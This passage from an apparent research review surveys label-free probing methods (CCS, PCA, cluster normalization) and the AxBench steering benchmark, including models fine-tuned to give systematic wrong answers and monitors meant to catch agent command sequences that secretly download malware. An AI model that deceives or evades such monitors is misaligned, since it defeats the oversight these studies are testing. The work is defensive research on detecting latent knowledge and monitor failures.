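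In a subtler test, the model had to choose the topic of a passage, and the prompt did not state Alice's answer for that passage. It showed her answering correctly on other passages except those about companies, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla then gave her wrong answer for companies but were still fairly accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means were less affected. A developer who checked one of these CCS probes only on passages about animals and films would have missed this error.

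The wording of the prompt also mattered. On TruthfulQA, accuracy with Chinchilla rose when the prompt told the model to take questions literally and avoid common myths. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues repeated this test with Mistral 7B on a similar dataset. The instruction raised PCA's accuracy from 66% to 79% and CCS's from 66% to 73%, while a probe trained on labels scored 81% with or without it. A developer who had no labels would have to choose a wording without knowing which one worked better.

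Developers can at least compare CCS probes trained from different seeds to see whether the data support more than one answer. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) reformulates CCS so that it has an exact solution, which avoids the sensitivity to starting points and performs about as well. This makes the method more convenient, but it also removes the differences between seeds that could reveal the ambiguity. Those differences were never a reliable sign, because with Alice's stated opinion Chinchilla's CCS probes no longer split into two groups and mostly agreed on the wrong feature.

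### How a word in both texts can mislead a probe

"Banana" appears in both texts of a contrast pair, so it should cancel out when a method compares them. Laurito and colleagues explain why it may not. A model can represent combinations of features as well as the features themselves. Suppose one number in the activations depends on the added word and the answer together:

| | Text that answers "positive" | Text that answers "negative" |
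|---|---|---|
| Review with Banana | 1 | −1 |
| Review with Shed | −1 | 1 |

This number has opposite signs in the two texts of every pair, as CCS requires. Its average over all the "positive" texts is 0, so the usual mean subtraction leaves it unchanged. A probe that uses it will label every Banana review "positive" and every Shed review "negative".

Their remedy, cluster normalization, first averages the two activations in each pair. This cancels both the combination and truth, because each has opposite values in the two texts. The difference between Banana and Shed reviews remains, so a clustering algorithm can separate the two groups. The method then subtracts means within each cluster. Among the Banana reviews, the combination is 1 in every "positive" text, so subtracting the mean of those texts removes it. Truth remains because each cluster contains both favourable and unfavourable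 reviews.

The table shows accuracy with Mistral 7B.

| Distractor | Method | Usual mean subtraction | Cluster normalization | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random word | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Cluster normalization recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases, but labels still gave better results in all of them. Normalization did not reduce sensitivity to the prompt, because a change of wording applies to every example and so creates no clusters to separate.

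Laurito and colleagues also found weaker distraction than Farquhar and colleagues had. Alice's opinion reduced most CCS probes on Mistral to chance accuracy, but only a few predicted her opinion. The result of the test with her dislike of companies did not replicate on any of three models. A developer therefore can't assume that a distractor will mislead probes on one model as much as on another.

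Canavan and colleagues later tried cluster normalization on mathematics problems in which a professor endorsed one of two solutions, but it gave no appreciable improvement. One possible reason is that the professor's answer was a different number in each problem, so the endorsements may not have formed the distinct clusters that the method needs.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

Besides planting distractors in the data, researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. With Bob in the prompt, for example, models trained on addition accepted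 a sum if its first digit was one too high, and models trained on capitals treated the largest city in a region as its capital.

In the hardest test, the researchers trained probes on Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset, where people could plausibly check the answers, and applied them to Bob's questions from the most difficult quarter. A probe could pass if it had learned what is true, but not if it had learned what the model will reply. The researchers measured how much the probes recovered of the gap between an AUROC of 0.53, from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and 0.87, from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts.

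| Probe, all using contrast pairs | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with labels | 75% | Not tested |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA | 54% | 36% |

The labelled probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, so the correct answer was still readable from the activations when the model gave a wrong one. CCS and PCA also detected it, with AUROCs of about 0.71. When Bob's questions were no harder than the training questions, the labelled probe recovered 89% of the gap.

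The last column is more damaging to label-free methods, whose supposed advantage is that they can train directly on hard data that nobody can label. Here, doing so reduced the share of the gap recovered by CCS from 54% to 15%, even though the researchers used correct answers to choose the probe's sign. One likely reason is that a mixture of Alice's and Bob's questions contains more features that could distract a probe. The label-free probes worked best on a set of easy questions that the model answered truthfully, and a developer who has such a set can usually label it.

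Varied wording also hurt CCS and PCA. When Mallen and colleagues replaced the single question format with a random mixture of ten or more for Mistral 7B, the share recovered by CCS fell from 67% to −1% and that of PCA from 59% to 6%. The labelled probe fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt with the same question about factual correctness reversed most of the loss for CCS and all of it for PCA.

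The label-free probes, CCS and PCA, had one advantage over labelled probes in that they rarely learned to predict the model's reply instead of the truth. Labelled probes sometimes did so in the model's later layers, and good scores on Alice's questions did not reveal it. For the label-free probes, scores on Alice's questions were a good guide to scores on Bob's. Mallen and colleagues reduced the risk for labelled probes by choosing the earliest layer that achieved 95% of the best improvement over chance on Alice's questions. They suggest looking for a labelled method that tends to ignore context, as the label-free probes do.

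### Features more salient than the truth

Canavan and colleagues designed their 2026 tests to more closely resemble the data a developer would have in practice. They assumed the developer has a base model, unlabelled examples of a hard task and labelled examples of a much easier one. They used Llama 3.1 models, which answered without any written reasoning.

| Method | Labels used |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly, or after examples with random labels | None |
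| Bootstrapped prompting, which reuses the model's earlier answers as examples | None |
| CCS and PCA probes | None for training, but some to choose the sign and layer |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Which of two numbers is larger |
| Supervised ceilings: a few-shot prompt and a probe | Gold labels for the hard task itself |

The tests also included randomly chosen directions as a baseline, along with several combinations of methods. The supervised ceilings show how much of a poor result is due to missing labels. If a probe trained on gold labels also fails, the activations at that layer may not contain the answer in a form that a linear probe can read.

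In the first tests, the 8B model compared a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. The researchers added one of three features to one of the two solutions, chosen at random, so the feature was unrelated to which one was correct.

| Added feature | Loss of accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor gives the same answer as one solution | More than 10 points |
| One solution has extra exclamation marks and other punctuation | Less than 5 points |
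| One solution is in the past or future tense | Less than 2 points |

The researchers suggest that methods lose more accuracy when the feature is more salient to the model. The professor's endorsement is also harder to ignore than the other two features because, in ordinary text, a professor's answer to a school mathematics problem is usually right, so following it is sensible. Only labels or a warning in the prompt would show that this professor is right half the time.

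Two further datasets contained naturally occurring distractors. LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Every method tracked leaning more closely than correctness when the prompt asked about leaning, and all methods except ensembles of PCA probes still did so when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. This includes the easy-to-hard probe, even though it was trained on labelled number comparisons.

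On Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, the question in the prompt was whether a comment was sexually explicit. Every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity, the distractor, about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. Bootstrapped prompting did not avoid the distractor on LIAR, and the PCA ensembles did not avoid the one on Civil Comments. A developer could not have picked the right method for either dataset without labels.

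These results weaken one argument for label-free methods, that a sentence describing the task can replace the labels. The sentence was clear in both cases, but it had no effect on most methods when another feature was stronger.

### Training sets with few or no bad examples

Safety datasets usually contain many harmless examples and few harmful ones. This imbalance should be a problem for CCS, which subtracts the mean from the Yes texts and the No texts separately. If every solution in a training set is incorrect, every text that answers Yes is false and every text that answers No is true. Subtracting each group's mean should then remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between Yes and No.

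This did not happen on GSM8K. With the 8B model, CCS and PCA probes trained only on incorrect solutions did as well as probes trained on balanced data, or better. Probes trained only on correct solutions did significantly worse, as expected. Canavan and colleagues call the first result surprising. It may be because some solutions look more obviously wrong than others. If the number that represents truth is −1.5 for one Yes text and −0.5 for another, subtracting the mean of −1 leaves −0.5 and 0.5, so a probe can still find the direction. Correct solutions may vary less in how right they look, which would explain the difference between the two cases, but nobody has tested this.

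The other dataset, Ctrl-Z, contained sequences of ten computer commands. GPT-4o mini wrote them while doing a system administrator's task, either honestly or while also trying to download and run malware. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of each training set. The methods had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones in a separate test set with different tasks.

When the training set was 99% or 100% safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It was trained only on number comparisons, so the share of safe examples could not affect it. It scored 0.87 with the 70B model but 0.67 with the 8B model, below the 0.75 that CCS achieved on balanced data. Labels on an easy task therefore helped only when the model was capable enough for the probe to transfer to the harder one.

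An AUROC of 0.87 is still low for a monitor. Suppose ten in 1,000 sequences are malicious, and the suspicion scores for safe and malicious sequences follow bell curves of equal width. If the developer accepts about ten false alarms, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.87 will catch about two of the malicious sequences, compared with about one at an AUROC of 0.75.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) say in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same work, that performance was already low on balanced data because of salient features such as length. The supervised ceiling could also be too high. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, and a probe trained on gold labels could use this difference.

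### Questions with no correct answer

A useful method should be uncertain when a question has no right answer or when the model doesn't know it. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political value statements, such as that the right to bear arms deserves recognition as a part of personal liberty. They wanted extreme scores for the mathematics and intermediate scores for the politics. They measured this as the share of the variation in scores that comes from within the mathematics problems:

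½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

G and P are the scores for mathematics and politics, with averages μ_G and μ_P. If a method scores correct solutions 4 and incorrect ones −4, Var(G) is 16.

| Scores on political statements | Result |
|---|---|
| Half at 1 and half at −1 | 94% |
| Half at 4 and half at −4 | 50% |
| Half at 9 and half at 7 | 33% |

In the last row, the method has mostly learned to distinguish politics from mathematics.

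With the 70B model, every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 60% on this measure, although some methods exceeded an AUROC of 0.8 on the mathematics. Even at 60%, the political scores would be spread 82% as widely as the mathematical ones if the averages were equal. CCS separated the two kinds of question, as in the last row. Bootstrapped prompting did well on the mathematics but, according to Canavan and colleagues, ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

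The probe that served as the ceiling did much better. It was trained with a target of 0.5 for the political statements, halfway between true and false. Labels can teach a method when to be uncertain, but someone has to recognise which questions have no answer. The researchers concede that mixing such different subjects is unrealistic and made the two sources easy to separate. A mixture of solvable and unsolvable questions from the same field would better test whether a model's confidence is useful.

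### A preference the model cannot guess

In one test, Wen and colleagues always labelled the poem about the sun as the better one. This test removes the target instead of adding a distractor. With Llama 70B, ICM did no better than guessing.

Wen and colleagues describe the preference as a concept that is not salient to the model. The model can recognise a poem about the sun, but nothing in the poems or the prompt gives it a reason to connect the sun with quality. A better search for coherent labels could not have supplied this connection.

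One sentence saying that the developer prefers poems about the sun would have made the task easy. The test therefore shows that a label-free method needs an adequate description of its target, but not that it needs labelled examples. Labels matter when people can recognise what they want but cannot fully describe it. Many safety concepts, unlike the sun preference, are partly familiar to a model, so a method might find the ordinary meaning of "harmful" but miss an exception that matters to the developer.

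### Combining several probes or a few easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tested two ideas for making label-free methods more robust. One was to combine many probes, in the hope that some tracked the truth. They took 128 or 256 directions, chosen at random or from the leading principal components, and added them to an ensemble one at a time. If a new probe disagreed with the ensemble on most examples, they reversed its sign so that the probes would not cancel out.

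As with judges who share a belief, adding probes strengthens whatever they have in common, such as a partial response to political leaning.

The other idea was to use labels on the easy task to choose among the probes. In one variant, the researchers gave each probe a weight proportional to e^(10A), where A is its AUROC on the number comparisons. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 counts about 20 times as much as one with 0.6. In another, they trained a single probe to minimise a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard task and the ordinary training loss on the easy one. Both assume that the directions separating true from false in number comparisons also do so in the hard task.

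The combinations sometimes did better than their parts, as the PCA ensembles did on LIAR, but none was reliable across the tests. Rescaling the probes so that each contributed equally led to worse results on the problems with a professor.

The researchers did not test fine-tuning on labels that a model generates for itself, which had given some of the best label-free results on ordinary benchmarks. They also did not run ICM. Their results show that common probes and prompts are fragile, but a fine-tuned model might handle the same distractors better.

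### When nothing signals a failure

Researchers found all these failures by checking answers against gold labels. Canavan and colleagues call a failure silent when no such labels exist to reveal it. Their example is a monitor meant to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the monitor had learned to detect something else, its developer might find out only after serious harm.

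Label-free measurements would not reliably reveal such a failure. Probes can agree with one another because they all track Alice's opinion, and bootstrapped prompting can produce high-confidence answers to questions about political values.

Anomaly detection offers a partial check. It tests whether the model's activations look unusual compared with those from trusted examples, rather than whether an answer is true. Mallen and colleagues collected the outputs of probes at every layer for Alice's easy questions and fitted a multidimensional bell curve to them. They flagged questions whose outputs lay far from its centre relative to the spread in each direction. Averaged over datasets, this distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95 for the best labelled probes and 0.90 for CCS. The detector was fitted without any examples of wrong answers, but it needed a set of questions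 on which the model was known to be truthful.

Mechanistic anomaly detection has not proved dependable. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many kinds of detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* and found none that was effective across all models and tasks. They think the technique may be useful where stakes are low but needs further progress for high-stakes uses.

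Developers can also plant distractors in their own data and see whether a method follows them, but this only tests for distractors they have thought of. A small set of trusted labels is more informative. Suppose a method is 80% accurate if it works and 50% accurate if it has found an unrelated feature. A developer who checks 30 random examples and accepts the method if at least 20 answers are right has about a 5% chance of accepting the unrelated feature and about a 3% chance of rejecting a working method. Such a sample would have exposed a method that followed political leaning on LIAR. But if only 1% of sequences were malicious, a sample of 30 would probably contain none of them.

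### How the five predictions fared

The stress tests support some of the five predictions from theory better than others.

| Prediction | Evidence from the stress tests |
|---|---|
| A more salient feature will replace the target | Strong support |
| Errors shared by every judge will survive | Not tested directly |
| Lopsided classes will cause failures that overall accuracy hides | Mixed |
| Label-free training will not supply a missing concept | Some support |
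| More unlabelled data will not remove systematic errors | Barely tested |

The prediction about salience holds for several models, methods and datasets, including ones with natural distractors, but it overstated the size of the effect. Some distractors reduced accuracy by only a few points, so a method can use a mixture of the target and another feature instead of switching completely.

A proper test for shared errors would use a false belief that the model itself holds. The quirky models do not provide this test, because their activations still contained the correct answers. Shrivastava and colleagues warn in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that label-free techniques may fail where consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong.

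The results on lopsided data differ between tasks. CCS performed well after training only on incorrect solutions, which counts against a general rule that lopsided data makes these methods perform poorly. The experiments measured AUROC, which a method cannot raise by calling everything safe, so they did not test whether high overall accuracy would hide the failures.

The poem test supports the fourth prediction only in a limited sense, because the model had the concept of the sun but lacked information about the target. CCS did worse when Mallen and colleagues trained it on every question, but that changed the kind of data as well as the amount. A clean test of more data would add examples of the same kind and keep the distractor equally common.

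## Benchmark comparisons: detecting and steering concepts with and without labels

Most of the methods tested so far had to read a single concept from a model, usually whether an answer was correct. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 concepts. It tests whether a direction can detect a concept in a text, and whether adding that direction to a model's activations makes the model write about the concept. Labels help far more with detecting concepts than with steering.

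### How AxBench works

The concepts are short descriptions such as "Golden Gate Bridge". They come from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written descriptions of autoencoder features. The features belong to Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Wu and colleagues tested each method at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

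Every concept has 144 labelled training examples. Half are replies that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote to include the concept, and half are replies that the Gemma model gave without steering. The detection test also contains some harder negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For a concept about bridges, this might be a text about dental bridges.

In the steering test, the model follows ten ordinary instructions per concept while a method adds its vector at 14 different strengths. Five instructions serve to choose the strength and five to measure the result. A language model acts as judge and gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

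3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

In one of their experiments with the benchmark, reported in *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) steered a model with a feature for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and then added a warning to drink responsibly. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score, the harmonic mean of the three ratings, was 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. With a feature for China, the model responded to a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by describing Beijing. It received 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 1 for fluency. The ordinary average of these ratings is 1, but the score was 0 because the harmonic mean is 0 whenever any rating is 0.

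### Labels help detection more than steering

The methods differ in what information about the concept people supply. Difference in means and the linear probe use all the labelled examples. Linear artificial tomography pairs activations at random, scales the differences to the same length, and takes their first principal component. The plain autoencoder method uses the feature whose description supplied the concept. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one vector both to detect the concept and to make the labelled replies more probable when added to the activations.

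| Method | Information about the concept | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Labelled examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | Labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labels | Labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | Unlabelled examples | 0.712 | 0.127 |
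| Autoencoder feature chosen by description | A description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | Examples with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting | A description | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Examples with the concept | Not tested | 0.615 |

For detection, "prompting" means asking another language model how strongly the concept is present. For steering, it means preceding the user's request with an instruction to include the concept.

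In detection, a labelled difference in means ranks a text with the concept above one without it 94% of the time, compared with 65% to 71% for the methods that find a direction without labels. Half of the training texts contained the concept, which made detection easier for these label-free methods, since a random sample of text would hardly ever mention a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge. The first principal component was computed only from texts with the concept, although using all the texts made no significant difference. When Wu and colleagues made the test more realistic by adding 3,600 texts without the concept, so that only about 1% contained it, the two methods based on principal components did substantially worse.

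Labels helped much less with steering than with detection. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than an autoencoder feature chosen by its description. Using labels to choose the feature instead raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

All these steering scores are low. A later study with a different judge, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026), found that unsteered models scored between 0.15 and 0.17 on AxBench. The weaker methods in the table may therefore have had almost no effect.

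ReFT-r1 did better, presumably because its training includes the effect on the model's replies. That cannot be the only reason, since another vector trained only to make the labelled replies more probable scored 0.026, and details of the training may matter a great deal. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a different add-on, a shift adapter, for the same 500 concepts on the smaller Gemma model, and the adapter steered about as well as LoRA.

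Prompting steered the models best and needed no labelled examples. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1's did not improve. Prompting is therefore the better choice for a developer who only wants a capable model to mention something.

### Why a good detector can be a poor steering vector

A probe is trained to separate two groups as cleanly as possible, so it can use numbers in the activation that are unrelated to the concept. Suppose the first number in an activation is flattery plus length, and the second is length alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives flattery exactly, so the best probe is (1, −1). If flattering and frank replies have the same average length, the difference in means lies along (1, 0). This direction is a worse detector because long frank replies can score as high as flattering ones. But adding (1, 0) to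 an activation raises flattery by 1 and leaves length unchanged, whereas adding (1, −1) raises flattery by 2 and reduces length by 1.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) treats the probe and the difference in means as the two ends of a family of directions controlled by a single setting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) measured how much each depends on the training sample. It trained each probe five times on different parts of the data and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine similarity of these pairs, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.82 with one model and 0.84 with another. For differences in means, it was 0.99 with both models.

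A direction can also represent a concept accurately and still have little effect on what the model writes. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, divide the effect of a small steering step into three factors. They choose a set of words that express the concept, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal, and show that

change in the probability of these words ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment.

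Capacity is how strongly the later layers react to any movement along the direction. Alignment is a correlation between −1 and 1, and is high when the reaction favours the concept's words over other words. Responsiveness depends only on the text so far and equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability the concept's words already have. This is 0.3 when q is 10% and 0.01 when q is 0.01%, so the same push has 30 times the effect in the first case. Steering a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in advice about tipping is hard because the relevant words were unlikely to begin with.

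Shafran and Geva measured capacity, responsiveness and alignment for 50 concepts in four models. At any given point in a text, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the total. Differences in means had 26% more capacity than linear probes and 90% more than random directions. Compared with steering when all three factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make the vector suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

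The best direction for a concept also differed between texts. In most of the models, the best directions for two texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A fixed steering vector is therefore a compromise between texts, which may help explain the uneven effects Braun found.

To improve the probes, Shafran and Geva restricted them to high-capacity directions. The median steering score rose by between 17% (Llama) and 118% (Gemma), while median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. The probes still needed labels, but finding the high-capacity directions did not, since capacity depends only on how the model's output responds to each direction. The improvement in steering therefore came from information about the model, not from more information about the concept.

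Some medical and software applications have the same gap between detection and control. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a study of clinical triage in which probes detected hazards with an AUROC of 0.98, but four interventions failed to make the model act on that information. A developer could still use the probe to flag hazards.

### Choosing features by what they do

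Neuronpedia's descriptions come from the texts that activate a feature most strongly, so they describe what the feature responds to. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that this is a poor basis for choosing a steering vector. They distinguish input features, which respond to certain words in a text, from output features, which make the model produce certain words. Few features do both strongly, and output features are mostly in the later layers.

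One feature in Gemma 2 2B responds to the word "primary". When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model began repeating "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Steering with a feature for hair at a suitable strength made the model continue "She saw a" with a description of a girl whose hair was a mess.

Arad and colleagues find output features with a score that requires no labelled examples. They use the model's output weights to list the 20 words that a feature's direction most promotes. Then they amplify the feature after the neutral opening "In my experience," and measure how much more probable the top word on the list becomes. They tested the score on AxBench's concepts with Gemma 2 9B.

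| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All autoencoder features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper describes a two- to threefold gain over the original AxBench results of 0.191 and 0.140, but the new scores are 1.9 and 1.2 times the researchers' own unfiltered results. The researchers used different instructions from the original study and a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may explain why even their unfiltered features scored higher than the original ones.

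When a feature fails the test, its concept also drops out of the average, so 0.546 is the score for concepts that autoencoder features can steer comparatively well. In a separate random sample, a much lower threshold of 0.01 eliminated about 60% of features. The study gives good evidence that researchers can predict without labels which features will steer, but weaker evidence that autoencoders can match LoRA on a concept a developer has chosen in advance.

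### Choosing and naming features with labels

Jørgensen and Hansen also kept the directions the autoencoder had learned without labels, but they used labelled data to choose and name them. Their data came from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they calculated the share of a post's words on which it was active, and counted the post as a match if that share exceeded a threshold. They then looked for the tag that best fitted these matches.

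A good fit meant most matching posts had the tag and most posts with the tag matched. The researchers adjusted this measure so it would not depend on how common a tag was. They dropped tags that appeared on fewer than 50 posts, removed features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

On Gemma 2 9B, the features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well than prompting. The result held at a layer the researchers had not used to tune the method. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. The chosen features steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia names, so the labelled data had improved the choice of features as well as their names.

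In AxBench, by contrast, choosing a feature with labels did not improve steering. The results probably differ because AxBench had to use a feature for each of its 500 concepts, even when the best match was poor, while Jørgensen and Hansen could search a large pool of features and tags and keep only the best pairs.

The comparison with LoRA is uneven for the same reason. LoRA's score comes from AxBench's own concepts, while the autoencoder's comes from simpler ones such as "baseball", and prompting also scored higher on the simpler ones. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that easier concepts do not fully explain the result. Judged only on whether the text contained the concept, their features came close to prompting, while features with Neuronpedia names remained well behind. But their method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well, and they call steering with features "controlled damage" that is less useful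 in production than in research.

Automatic descriptions of features can be badly wrong, even when the features are used only for detection. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that identified Italian examples with an AUROC of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone looking for a feature about Italy would have missed it. This kind of error could explain much of the difference in AxBench between features chosen by description and those chosen with labels.

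### Autoencoder probes against ordinary probes

Anyone with enough labels to choose a feature could instead use them to train a probe directly. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines, happy tweets and ungrammatical sentences. For the autoencoder probes, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a linear classifier on them. They trained the ordinary probes on the model's activations, using the same labels.

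The researchers tested whether autoencoder probes help someone who already has the ordinary methods. For each dataset, they picked the probe that did best on validation data, first from the ordinary methods alone and then with autoencoder probes added, and compared the two picks on test data. With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder probe did best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding these probes slightly lowered the average test result.

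Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoder probes did not improve the average result when training data was scarce, imbalanced or mislabelled, even though a short list of meaningful features leaves less room for overfitting. They tested training sets with as few as two examples, classes split as unevenly as 5% to 95%, and data with up to half the labels randomly flipped.

They also tended to do worse on data that differed from the training set. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. The feature was not active on the French phrase, although its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not exclude French.

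One test involving wrong labels favoured the autoencoder. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the majority view of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. Measured against that majority view, a single autoencoder feature for ungrammatical text was about as accurate overall as the probes trained on the dataset, but considerably more accurate on the sentences with disputed labels. It must therefore have been less accurate on the other sentences. The result fits the theory of inherited errors, because the autoencoder had learned its feature without the labels and the researchers used them only to select it. However, the result comes from just one dataset, and the language models may have been wrong about some of the disputed sentences.

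### Synthetic data and an AI judge

AxBench's detection test is easier than it looks. A classifier that only counts words, without using a language model's activations, reached an AUROC of 0.914, almost as high as the autoencoder features chosen with labels. Many concepts are tied to particular words. GPT-4o mini also wrote the training texts with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it, so a labelled method could learn to distinguish the two models' writing instead of detecting the concept. The harder negatives reduce this problem but probably do not eliminate it. The 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues are more varied, and many contain text by people, but their study does not include label-free probes for comparison.

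Labelled directions can also pick up accidental patterns. Xenos and colleagues took ten AxBench concepts and skewed the training data so that about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. The score of a direction based on labelled averages fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. Their own method, contrastive covariance steering (unrelated to contrast-consistent search, which has the same initials), compares the target with several other labelled concepts and removes directions along which those concepts vary more than the target does. It scored 0.543 on the same skewed data, without any topic labels. A developer who labels a concept correctly can therefore still get a vector for something else, and labels for a few other concepts can help correct it.

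The judge also makes mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model with a feature tagged "training", and it drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy". The judge scored this 0 for containing the concept, although hypertrophy means muscle growth. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat more generous ratings than the judge, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another. Xenos and colleagues asked 23 people to rate 296 replies produced by four steering methods and an unsteered model. Their ratings ranked the five in the same order as the AI judge's. The order of methods is therefore more trustworthy than the exact scores, which also differ between studies that use different judges.

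### Labels that cost almost nothing

GPT-4o mini produced AxBench's examples for less than $0.00006 each, so the 144 examples for one concept cost less than one cent, and the full set for 500 concepts cost less than five dollars. Lambert puts the price of one human preference at a dollar or more, so 144 human labels for a single concept would cost at least $144. If a language model can write good examples of a concept, saving money on labels is not a good reason to use a label-free method for it.

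This argument does not extend to concepts for which a language model would write wrong or unrepresentative examples. A model can easily write a reply about a bridge, but it is much less clear that a model could write realistic examples of a more capable model hiding its intentions, and no one could easily check them. AxBench does not cover such cases, because its labels are easy to produce and mostly right.

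### From topics to behaviour

The steering test also rewards a model for working a concept into its reply, which is quite different from making the model honest. Safety work often tries to remove a behaviour or change a decision. Xenos and colleagues found that the ranking of methods can change when the target is not a topic. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 9B, with AxBench scored from 0 to 2 and the others from 0 to 100.

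| Test | No steering | Prompting | Difference in means | Contrastive covariance steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench topics | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 92.2 |
| Personality traits | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Emotions | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |

Prompting was clearly best for topics, but it made answers on TruthfulQA worse than they were without steering. Contrastive covariance steering beat prompting on the last three tests with all three models. The prompts were single short instructions, and better ones might have narrowed the gap. Even so, AxBench's results do not justify dismissing steering vectors for behaviour. All the steering methods in this comparison used labelled examples, so it does not show whether label-free directions would improve in the same way. It also does not measure side effects on refusals and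 other safety behaviour.

### Learning a direction or picking one

In AxBench, labels improved concept detection mainly by making it easier to pick the right autoencoder feature. The autoencoder had already learned, without labels, features that could detect most of the concepts. Picking features with labels instead of descriptions raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. Using labels to learn a new direction, the difference in means, raised it to 0.942, so picking features accounts for about 90% of the total gain.

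Picking a feature should also, in principle, take fewer labels than training a probe, since 14 labels that each rule out half the candidates can single out one of 16,000 features. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoder features didn't help on average, even with very small training sets. Real features match a concept imperfectly, and a probe can combine information from the whole activation. In most cases, someone with enough labels to pick a good feature might as well train an ordinary probe.

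For steering, the need for labels depends on whether a suitable feature already exists. If one does, as with the topics that Jørgensen and Hansen kept, labels are needed only to find and name it, and a label-free output score can help discard features that will not work. Otherwise, a direction has to be learned, and the most successful directions in AxBench were trained on labelled replies.

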